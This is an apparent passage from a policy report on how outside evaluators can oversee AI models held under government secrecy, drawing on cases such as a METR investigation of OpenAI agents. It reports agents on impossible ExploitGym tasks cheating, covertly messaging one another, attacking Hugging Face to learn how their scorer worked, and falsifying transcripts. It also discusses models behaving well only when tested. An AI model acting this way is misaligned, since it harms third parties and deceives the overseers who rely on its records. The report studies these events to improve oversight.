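The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Roughly 30 to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but they all installed software from the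 same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the scoring program worked, not to steal answers.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for each sender's transcript. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record to show a different command from the one that had run. All the falsifications they found were small experiments.

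The report also describes its weaknesses. Nobody could read that much text in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. On their first visit they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them far more data. They did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of a project, was the name of an agent.

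Because the report was public, people with no connection to OpenAI could use it:

- Hugging Face could compare it with its own records. The company had reported cutting the agents off on 13 July, and the transcripts agreed.
- ExploitGym's developers could look for the impossible tasks and remove them.
- Any company whose agents share a software store could check whether they were leaving each other messages.
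- Other evaluators learned that an agent can falsify a transcript, so they had a reason to keep a second record that it can't reach.

If the agents had belonged to a secret government programme, Hugging Face would probably still have noticed the break-in, but it might never have learned who was responsible. The other three groups would have depended on an official deciding to warn them.

### The UK institute's cyber ranges

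A cyber range is a practice network on which people or models can rehearse an attack. One range the UK AI Security Institute uses, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Later that month the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the range in two of ten attempts.

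The institute gave the number of attempts, so readers could judge how much the results proved. At 95% confidence, three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and two in ten with a rate between 3% and 56%. These results were too uncertain to show that Mythos Preview was the better hacker.

The institute also explained that the range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result did not show that the model could break into a well-protected network. A security manager at a small firm where nobody watches the network at night had good reason to worry, while one at a large bank could see that the test left out most of the bank's defences. Neither could have judged how far the warning applied to her if officials had said only that the model was dangerous.

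### What developers already hold back

OpenAI set limits on the Hugging Face investigation too. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR has said an investigation covering such root causes could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model involved had been trained and used. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected their decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by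 their conclusions.

OpenAI had agreed in advance that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work and state on the first page whether the company had removed anything important without the text showing it. They wrote that it had removed nothing important except where noted in the report. Readers could therefore judge roughly how much they were missing. An agency that ran a classified model could refuse to allow such a statement, or classify the fact that an investigation had taken place.

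### Nondisclosure agreements and prepublication review

Suppose one of the cleared evaluators who tested the hypothetical model M wants to publish an article about it. Some of her report is unclassified, including a line about the agency's refusal to let her team examine M's internal activity.

She has already signed at least one nondisclosure agreement. The basic one, Standard Form 312, lasts for life unless the government releases her from it. It doesn't require her to submit everything she writes, but she must ask if she isn't sure whether something is classified. The stricter agreement for compartmented intelligence requires her to submit any writing that might contain or draw on such intelligence, and to wait for written permission before she shows it to a publisher.

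Her employer's contract can also restrict the release of unclassified information. A standard Pentagon clause requires a contractor to get written approval before releasing any unclassified information about the contract, unless it is already public or comes from fundamental research. The contracting officer could therefore refuse to let her publish the line about M's internal activity without anyone having to argue that publishing it would harm national security.

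If she submits her article to the Pentagon, its review office sends copies to the offices whose information the article might contain, and each can ask for cuts. If M had been trained on another agency's intercepted messages, that agency would probably want to see the article too. She can rewrite a passage, argue for keeping it, appeal inside the department or sue. She might be able to keep a sentence by showing that she took the fact from a published source, but officials sometimes object even then, because a cleared author who repeats a fact can seem to confirm it.

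### *Snepp* and later challenges

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book in 1977 about the American withdrawal from Vietnam without sending it to the agency first. The government argued in court that he had broken his promise to submit it, but did not claim that the book contained any classified information. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled for the government by six votes to three, without hearing oral argument. The Court let the government take everything he had earned from the book and left in place an order that he submit his future writing.

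An evaluator could therefore be punished for publishing an article that revealed no secrets, if she had agreed to submit it for review and did not. Seizing the profits would have little effect on a nonprofit that gives its reports away. A court order or the loss of her clearance and her employer's contracts would matter more.

Judges have put some limits on the system. In *United States v. Marchetti* (1972), a federal appeals court held that the CIA could stop a former employee from publishing information only if it was classified and not already public, and that the agency should respond to a submission within 30 days. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), another appeals court held that judges should make sure the CIA had a good explanation for each deletion but defer to its judgement about which disclosures would do harm.

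Reviews still often take much longer than 30 days. Melvin Goodman, a former CIA analyst, waited about 11 months for the agency to review one of his books. That would be too long to hold back a warning about a fault in M. He and four other former officials challenged the review systems of several agencies as too vague and too slow. They lost in the Fourth Circuit in 2021, in *Edgar v. Haines*, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

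Reviewers can also face political pressure. In 2020 a career official spent months working with John Bolton, President Trump's former national security adviser, on his memoir and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and he disagreed. Bolton published anyway. A judge refused to block the book because copies were already all over the country, but thought Bolton had probably broken his agreement. The Justice Department dropped the case in 2021, under a new president.

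Bolton had a large publisher and his own lawyers. An evaluator whose next contract depended on the same agency would find it much harder to take such a risk.

### Other lawful routes

If the reviewers refuse, she can challenge the classification of M's test results. The agency should give an initial answer within 60 days, and after 120 days without one she can go to the interagency panel that hears appeals. But Executive Order 13526 doesn't allow this procedure for documents that people must submit for prepublication review, so she would have to challenge the marking on the original results and then return to her article. Even if she won, the contract clause on unclassified information would still apply.

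Uncleared people can ask for a mandatory declassification review. They must describe a document well enough for the agency to find it, which is hard if they don't know it exists. The agency normally has up to a year to decide, and the requester can then appeal to the same panel. The order excludes information that is the subject of pending litigation, so someone who has already sued for a document may have to wait for the case to end.

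Anyone can also file a request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sue if the agency refuses. A judge independently decides whether one of the law's exemptions applies, but usually relies on written statements from the agency. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2025), explained that these statements are enough if they give reasonably specific reasons, the information logically fits the exemption, and there is no contrary evidence or sign of bad faith. A requester without a clearance can rarely produce contrary evidence because she hasn't seen the document.

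The process is also slow. The backlog of requests reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. Even simple requests to the Education Department, which holds few military secrets, took an average of 171 days.

An inspector general is more useful to her if she wants the problem fixed than if she wants it made public. If M belonged to an intelligence agency, she could report a serious problem to the inspector general as an "urgent concern". The inspector general would have 14 days to decide whether the complaint was credible. If it was, the agency's head would have seven days to send it to the intelligence committees of Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about Trump's call with Ukraine's president, even though an inspector general had found it credible and urgent. The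 committees got it only after the inspector general told them it existed.

Congress can release classified information itself, though it rarely does. The Senate's intelligence committee can vote to do so, and if the president objects, the full Senate decides. Individual senators more often ask an agency to declassify something. For example, Senators Ron Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the CIA's director asking for a quick review of a report on the agency's intelligence activities. The CIA then released only a redacted version of the senators' letter, because parts of it quoted or summarised classified information, according to a case summary by the Justice Department (2025).

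### CAISSI stops publishing

These routes would matter little if agencies published their results willingly. The Commerce Department's testing centre, then called CAISI, used to do so. In September 2025 it published an evaluation describing security weaknesses in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and on 1 May 2026 it published another on DeepSeek V4 Pro. American companies could use these reports to decide whether to build products on the models.

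In June, officials told the centre to stop. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports of the order. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), he supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and American companies.

Publication may not have stopped completely in June. On 13 August Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote to the commerce secretary to complain that the centre had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). This suggests that officials may still have been releasing other material. By 8 November, however, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S.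 Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research.

These accounts describe an instruction not to publish, not a decision to classify. If an assessment is merely unpublished, the centre's staff can give it to an uncleared METR researcher whenever their superiors and the developer agree, and can post it online once the policy changes. If it is classified, the researcher needs a clearance, and an official has to declassify the report or remove the secret parts before anyone can post it. A person who leaks an unclassified report may lose her job, and could be prosecuted if it contains a company's trade secrets, but she would not normally be charged with revealing national security information.

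The public learns equally little in both cases. FOIA might not help much with unclassified assessments either, because the centre tests unreleased models under agreements with developers, and another FOIA exemption protects confidential business information.

### The senators' letter of 3 August

In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), published by Adam Schiff's office, five Democratic senators sent nine questions to six officials, seeking the rules behind the government's new system for reviewing models. They cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for the government to take an active role, so they were not asking it to stop testing.

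Besides asking about the role of outside experts and the chance to appeal, they asked which laws the administration was relying on to restrict models and how it decided whether a way around a model's safeguards was a narrow flaw or an unacceptable risk. They also asked about changes that officials had asked developers to make, sometimes informally, and whether anyone was keeping the records that federal law requires. If nobody records a conversation, the public can't get a record of it later through a FOIA request.

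The senators also wrote that customers may choose Chinese models if American ones can disappear without warning under rules that nobody can read. They wanted Congress to replace the arrangement with a public framework in law. They did not mention the halt to CAISI's publications.

They asked for an answer within 30 days, but a letter can't compel one, and the five belonged to the minority party. One of them, Mark Warner, is vice chair of the Senate's intelligence committee (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). If a senator in that position had to ask in public how the system worked, an evaluator who took her concerns to Congress might find that its members knew less than she did.

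### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 7 August the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sent FOIA requests to four agencies for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the terms on which companies took part and the legal basis. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains.

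The group asked for a fast decision because the value of the records was "measured in weeks", according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026). New models were already going through the review. Congress also had until 30 September to renew legal protections that the government said it needed for GOLD EAGLE, a related cybersecurity clearinghouse.

By 15 September the group had received 132 pages from the White House science office. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) published some of them, with nearly everything greyed out. The pages showed almost nothing except that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead lawyer said the group would keep pressing for the framework itself. The same day, the two sides told the court they had narrowed the request to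 four categories of records.

The government answered on 30 October that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release no part of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list the government had to supply with its refusal. Bot Mutiny is a small website, but it worked from the letter and list Protect Democracy had posted, and The Information also reported the refusal.

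| Records | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a cybersecurity law; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model | 46 | National security; a cybersecurity law; confidential business information |

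The draft order is another example of a document withheld without being classified. The government claimed the national security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information, for the other 29 records. It did not claim it for the draft order, though that was the only record it identified as covering the framework's legal basis.

A judge might want to know when the 28 messages were classified and at what level. The government had sent them to private companies, so if they were classified at the time, the recipients should have had clearances and secure computers. If they became classified later, the order's stricter rules for classifying a document after a FOIA request might apply. The level is unclear from the letter because the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage", which matches neither the order's wording for Secret nor that for Top Secret.

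Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on these claims by 6 November. The judge could order the government to release some of the text or could inspect the documents privately. But Protect Democracy has already lost much of the benefit it wanted from a quick answer, because the review of new models continued while it waited.

### How much detail is dangerous

Secrecy serves a purpose when a release would teach attackers a method or let developers train on the tasks. A score alone does neither, but it can still help an enemy. He could buy an account for a commercial model and measure it himself, but he couldn't do that with M, so a published score would give him new information. The case for hiding exact measurements of hacking ability is therefore stronger for state-controlled models than for commercial ones.

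In Tech Policy Press, AI policy consultant Michelle De Mooy proposed letting officials classify specific technical findings, but not the existence, length or outcome of a review. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed and what it decided, and prompt notice, with a reason, whenever it restricts one.

Suppose that before testing M, the agency decided to keep any model that completed more than 60% of 40 hacking tasks off its working network. M completed 31, or 77.5%. Officials could release this result in several ways.

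| What officials release | What a reader learns | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The agency tested M | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| M failed | M was over the limit | M is good at hacking |
| M failed a test of 40 tasks with a limit of 60% | M completed at least 25 | A rough minimum for M's ability |
| M completed 31 of 40 | Its true success rate is probably between 62% and 89% | A fairly good measure of M's ability |
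| The transcripts | How M succeeded and whether it cheated | Methods that might work elsewhere |

The third form includes most of what the public needs to question the agency's decision, and reveals only a little more to an enemy than the second does. If officials connected M to the network anyway, a member of Congress could ask why.

The number of trials is especially valuable for findings about a model's behaviour. If M never sabotaged code in 100 trials, its true rate of sabotage could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 trials, the limit would be 0.3%. An agency that gave M 10,000 programming jobs might expect up to 300 acts of sabotage in the first case and 30 in the second. Officials could describe both results as a pass. It's hard to see how an enemy could use the number of trials, so there is little reason to leave it out.

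Publishing a useful threshold would be difficult. De Mooy compares it to the export rules for encryption, which for decades gave companies a published limit on key length. Anyone can measure the length of a key, but if the government announced that it would review any model that completed 60% of its secret tasks, a developer without the tasks could not tell whether its model met the threshold. The government could use public tasks instead, but then a developer could train its model on them, or make it fail on purpose. The computing power used in training is easy to measure without a secret test, but De Mooy regards it as only a rough screen, because cheap further training can make a model much more capable.

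Even a general description of a test can change how models behave. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym. They concluded from it that the scorer would check their transcripts to see whether they had used the intended flaw, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI had never switched that check on. The agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, and they would have passed if they had submitted them. The published description therefore encouraged them to falsify transcripts and discouraged this easier way to cheat. But keeping the scorer secret did not make the test safe either, because the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn what the paper had left out.

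A pass-or-fail summary would also have left out most of what made the METR report useful. If OpenAI had announced only that its agents had failed a safety test, other companies would not have known to look at their software stores. Publishing a finding like that late is often better than not publishing it. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw and wait, often for 90 days, before they publish. If a fault in M also affected commercial models, an agency could likewise warn their developers at once and publish after the repair.

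The public would still have to trust that the agency had run the test properly and reported the result truthfully. The agency could earn some of that trust by publishing its limit before it tested M. Then it could not quietly raise the limit from 60% to 80% after seeing that M had completed 31 of the 40 tasks.

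## Arrangements that could keep outsiders involved

An agency that published its pass mark before testing a model would still be judging its own work. An outside check would give the public better reason to believe the result. AI companies and policy researchers have suggested several ways to arrange one, and the US government already has bodies that review classified weapons work with some independence.

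How much an outside reviewer can achieve depends mostly on how deeply she can examine the model, who chooses her, who pays her, whether someone who dislikes her findings can end her work, and whether she can publish without permission from the people she has criticised.

### Federally funded research centres

On 9 October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal by one of its fellows, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, to change how the government tests models under Executive Order 14409. The NSA's director helps to set the order's secret cyber benchmark and decides which models meet it. Liu wants federally funded research and development centres to do the testing between those two steps.

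Federally funded research and development centres are private organisations, usually run by universities or nonprofits, that work for the government under long-term agreements. Federal contracting rules let them see sensitive government and company data that ordinary contractors can't. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest, disclose their affairs fully to their sponsoring agency and not compete with private companies for federal work. An agreement lasts up to five years, and the sponsor reviews whether it still needs the centre before renewing.

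Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. The full plan, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), has five steps:

1. The agencies that the order names write the classified benchmark.
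2. A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon assigns a centre, and the developer gives that centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs and the exact version of its code.
4. It sends its sponsor a classified report, which states for each threshold whether the model exceeds it, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined. The report also covers methods and limitations.
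5. The NSA's director reads the record and decides.

The plan would put the evidence in writing before the director decided. If he declined to designate a model that a centre had found to exceed the threshold, an inspector general could later ask why. The "undetermined" category is useful too, because it lets testers admit that they ran out of time or suspected the model of hiding its ability.

Liu estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, compared with $10 million for the Commerce Department's entire testing centre. The work would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, less than 1% of the ceiling Congress sets for the Pentagon's centres. She allots 20 to 30 of those staff-years to testing 15 to 30 models, or roughly one per model. A centre would need about 12 people working full time on each model to finish within the order's 30 days. She calls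 the staffing figures very general and hypothetical because the Pentagon doesn't publish what each centre uses now.

She argues that the centres are independent because developers don't fund them. Their sponsors restrict outside work, so a centre has no customer to lose by reporting that a company's model is dangerous. This removes one conflict of interest but leaves the one that matters most for a state-controlled model, the centres' dependence on their government sponsors. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. If that centre reported that the NSA's benchmark was badly designed, it would be criticising the agency that decides whether to renew its agreement. The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three centres.

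The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new centre for the Commerce Department and argues that a long partnership with a sponsor "ensures alignment with government priorities". Such alignment is useful when the agency wants help, but a drawback when it needs criticism. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated", but considers them a significant improvement on the current system.

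She is probably right. A second team could catch a broken tool or a miscounted score. It would be much less likely to find that the government was measuring the wrong thing, because the agencies would set the benchmark before the centre started, and it covers only cyber ability.

Liu borrows the division of labour from FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use. Outside assessors write a report, and officials make the decision. But in FedRAMP the cloud company normally hires and pays the assessor, and the security standards are public, so anyone can see what the assessor was supposed to check. In Liu's version, the assessor depends on the government instead of the company, and the standards are secret.

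The centre's report would also go only to officials. The government could make the plan more useful to the public by announcing each year how often the director had departed from a centre's finding, without naming models. A high number would give Congress a reason to ask questions.

Other researchers would admit evaluators from outside the defence world. Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* collects responses from staff at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Theo Bearman of the institute saw "no apparent role for independent third-party evaluators" in the benchmarking. He doubted that government testers alone could keep up with new models, and suggested access standards that would let qualified outsiders test them too. O'Brien recommended a reserve of experts who are cleared before an emergency begins. Both measures would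 be needed, because access standards would be of little use to evaluators who had to wait eight months for a clearance.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with much of the access its staff have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders can't assess safety properly by testing a finished model shortly before its release. Some of the worst dangers may arise much earlier, when only the developer is using the model. For example, the model might tamper with its successor's training. Other dangers depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every internal use. Testing can also miss dangers if the model recognises tests and behaves well during them.

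Apollo's best example is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during internal testing. An evaluator who waited for the final version would have been too late to prevent it.

The next day, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove each claim and publish the result. This gives the evaluators something definite to test, but it also lets the developer steer them towards questions it expects to answer well, unless the evaluators can add claims of their own. Apollo warned that embedding would achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings.

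#### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic has gone furthest in involving outside evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR's embedded staff can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about its risks, incidents or practices, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three access tiers get less information but have similar rights to publish.

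These terms came from bargaining. Earlier the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had since become more open. METR had publicly asked developers for private staff interviews, prompt publication and openness about redactions. An evaluator with a good reputation can bargain like this with a company that wants its approval, but an intelligence agency with a secret model needs that approval much less.

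Payment is less settled. Anthropic will fund work by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Nonprofits would pay for their own pilots, which avoids that conflict of interest but limits the work to what donors can afford.

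#### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal activity.

Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the researchers may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, though they can suggest whom to include. OpenAI can withhold data for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the data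 would look bad.

Under an unusual restriction, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it in another way, Mowshowitz reports. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would know that something was missing.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour. The staff get six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI must approve each person but doesn't pay them. They can ask for more access, and will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. They can't publish any results about models that OpenAI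 keeps for internal use.

That last restriction is the closest commercial parallel to classifying a model. The public won't see the full findings, but they will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody outside the company's management will read them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but according to Mowshowitz, it had asked for a broader survey that included internal incidents. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them.

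None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and the evaluators have no access to the company's Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. All three had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. They may resent being fired, but they also know where the evidence is likely to be.

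Any government could easily copy one feature of the pilots, which is that Apollo and Transluce can explain what they could not examine and how that affected their conclusions. Readers can then give less weight to a reassuring report based on only part of the evidence.

### If every employee needed a clearance

If the government took over one of these companies and classified its frontier work, the company's employees and the evaluators embedded with them would need clearances. The average wait for a contractor's Top Secret clearance is 243 days, almost six times as long as Transluce's pilot and about twice as long as Apollo's. Short pilots would make sense only if the evaluators already had clearances. A government that wanted embedded evaluators would have to offer placements lasting years or keep a pool of cleared people ready.

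Requiring clearances would also change who can do the evaluations. OpenAI already approves each member of Transluce's team, and the government would have to approve them too. The government would exclude most foreign citizens, so Apollo, which has its roots in London, might have to build a different team from the one that developed its methods.

"Employee-level access" would also give an evaluator much less, because employees would lose access to each other's work. At a commercial developer, an evaluator who notices something strange in a training log can ask the engineer who ran the training. If the government had put training data and military customisation in separate compartments, that engineer might not know the answer, or might not be free to give it. An evaluator with an average employee's access would then see one small part of the model's development. She would need access across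 all the compartments, closer to what an inspector has, and few employees would have that.

Classification would do the most damage to evaluators' right to publish. Anthropic can promise not to veto METR's findings because the information belongs to Anthropic. If the government owned it, that promise would not bind the officials who decided what was secret. They could even classify the list of what METR could not examine, which would remove the safeguard that makes the current pilot reports worth reading.

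Outside evaluators might keep some of their access if the government classified only its own customised copy of a model. METR could keep working at the company and observe the training of the commercial version. Faults that arose in that training would probably carry over to the government's copy, and METR could publish them without handling classified information. But it would know nothing about faults that the customisation introduced.

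### The White House accord's external auditor

In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed an accord at the White House. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices.

The pledge covers more companies than the embedding promises of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is weaker. It is voluntary, and the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public, as Tom's Guide points out. A company could presumably satisfy the wording by hiring a consultancy to review its procedures once a year. OpenAI says its November pilots support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement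 with four firms*. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge of employee-level access.

The accord would do little for outside evaluators once a model was classified, because the promises were made by the companies and not by the agency that had commissioned the model or taken it over. The agency could still accept an auditor chosen by the company, and might prefer one with cleared staff, such as a large consulting firm that already does defence work. That firm would have even more reason than Accenture to please its customers, because they would include both the company and the agency.

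### JASON

JASON, a group of cleared scientists who advise the government, works under a contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that runs several federal research centres. Agencies request and pay for studies through that contract. No law establishes the group. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, Congress told the Pentagon to seek JASON's advice on a continuing basis, but this did not make it a government body with powers of its own.

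JASON's few dozen members choose new members themselves, so no agency can fill the group with friendly experts. In 2002, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to add people of its own choosing and ended its support when JASON refused. Another Pentagon office took over the funding. When the Pentagon withdrew in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration took over.

JASON members also have other jobs. A physicist whose JASON contract ends still has her university salary, so she can be blunt. METR's staff would have no such separate income if classified work made up most of METR's budget.

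JASON's members hold high clearances and spend several weeks each summer hearing classified briefings and reading documents, but the sponsor decides what to show them. They mostly review evidence that others have produced. For a classified model, JASON could judge whether an agency's tests supported its conclusions, but it could hardly run thousands of trials itself in a summer.

The sponsor also controls publication. Many JASON reports are public, but others remain classified. In 2006 the group reviewed research on how the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons age, and concluded that most types would last at least 100 years, about twice as long as earlier official estimates. The full report was secret, but the government released a short summary that included this finding. The summary revealed no weapon designs, and it gave members of Congress a strong argument against hurrying to build a factory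 for new cores.

### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988, after years of accidents and contamination at the Energy Department's weapons plants. The Board is an independent agency with its own budget from Congress. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent. No more than three can belong to the same party, and none may work for the Energy Department or have significant financial ties to it or its contractors.

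The law gives the Board access to the department's sites, staff and records. It can hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and its inspectors work permanently at several of the most important sites. It can make recommendations to the energy secretary but can't order the department to do anything. It sends the secretary a draft of each recommendation for comment, then publishes the final version without any classified information. The secretary normally has 45 days to publicly accept or reject it.

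A similar board for AI could make officials answer criticism they would rather ignore. If it recommended that an agency stop using a model to write software until someone had checked it for sabotage, the agency could refuse, but it would have to put its refusal on record. The Board's inspectors also publish short weekly reports, so the public learns about many small problems before they become large ones.

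Congress would need to be careful about copying the Board's duties, which exclude the safety of nuclear weapons themselves. The Board can see weapons information, but only when it needs it to judge the safety of a plant. An AI board with the same exclusion could inspect the data centre but not evaluate the model.

The Energy Department has resisted giving the Board access, and in 2018 it issued an order that limited which facilities and information the Board could see. Congress responded the next year by amending the law to guarantee "prompt and unfettered access", and the department revised its order. The Board's own chairman had proposed abolishing it in 2017, arguing that it was no longer needed.

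Vacancies are a less visible threat to the Board. It needs three members for a quorum, and in 2025 it fell below that number. Its staff could go on inspecting, but without a quorum the Board can't use all its powers. A president who disliked the Board could weaken it by not nominating anyone, without having to persuade Congress to close it.

### The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation

Congress set up the Pentagon's testing office in 1983 because the armed forces were buying weapons that failed in use. The president appoints its director from civilian life, with the Senate's consent. The director reports to the defense secretary without going through the officials who buy the weapons, and has a legal right to any Pentagon records the director considers necessary. The president can remove the director, but must give Congress the reasons.

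The military services usually run the tests. The director approves the test plans, watches the tests and reports whether the weapon works. The manufacturer's employees generally can't take part as they would in their own trials. This arrangement would suit AI well in one respect, because models would be tested in the conditions where soldiers will use them. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results are informative outside the setting of the test.

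The law also gives the director some power to slow a purchase. A major weapon normally can't go into full production until the director has sent a report on its testing to the secretary and Congress. This works for a missile, because the Pentagon can buy a few and test them before ordering hundreds. Software doesn't have to be manufactured, so an agency could put a model on every computer in a command on the first day. A law for AI would have to block wide deployment instead of full production.

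The director sends Congress a report every year, and if any version is classified, the law requires an unclassified one as well. Much of what the public knows about faults in American weapons comes from these reports. But in January 2022 the office began producing a separate edition for officials that included unclassified details withheld from the public, so the public edition could meet the legal requirement and still leave out the most useful facts.

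In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46. The director kept the same access rights but had far fewer people to use them. An office of that size could examine only a few AI models well, and it also has to cover ships, aircraft and missiles.

### A public report with a classified annex

All of these reviewers could publish their conclusions with as much evidence as possible and put the rest in a classified annex. JASON's summary on plutonium and the annual weapons-testing reports follow roughly this pattern. Transluce's report on OpenAI will similarly have a public version and a complete one for the board committee, though neither will be classified.

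For the invented model M, the public part could state that M had failed a test of 40 hacking tasks with a limit of 60%, and that it sabotaged code more often when it showed no sign of recognising a test. The annex would contain M's exact scores, the transcripts and the unpatched flaw in power companies' software. Officials with the right clearances could check the conclusions against this evidence, and everyone else could use the public part to work out what to ask them.

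The main weakness of dividing a report into a public part and an annex is that somebody has to decide what goes in each. If the agency decides after reading the findings, it will tend to put embarrassing material in the annex. The evaluators and the agency could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on questions that the public part must answer, whatever the results. Evidence from secure enclaves, or from tests that outsiders write and cleared staff run, would be easiest to publish if they had also agreed in advance what form the score would take.

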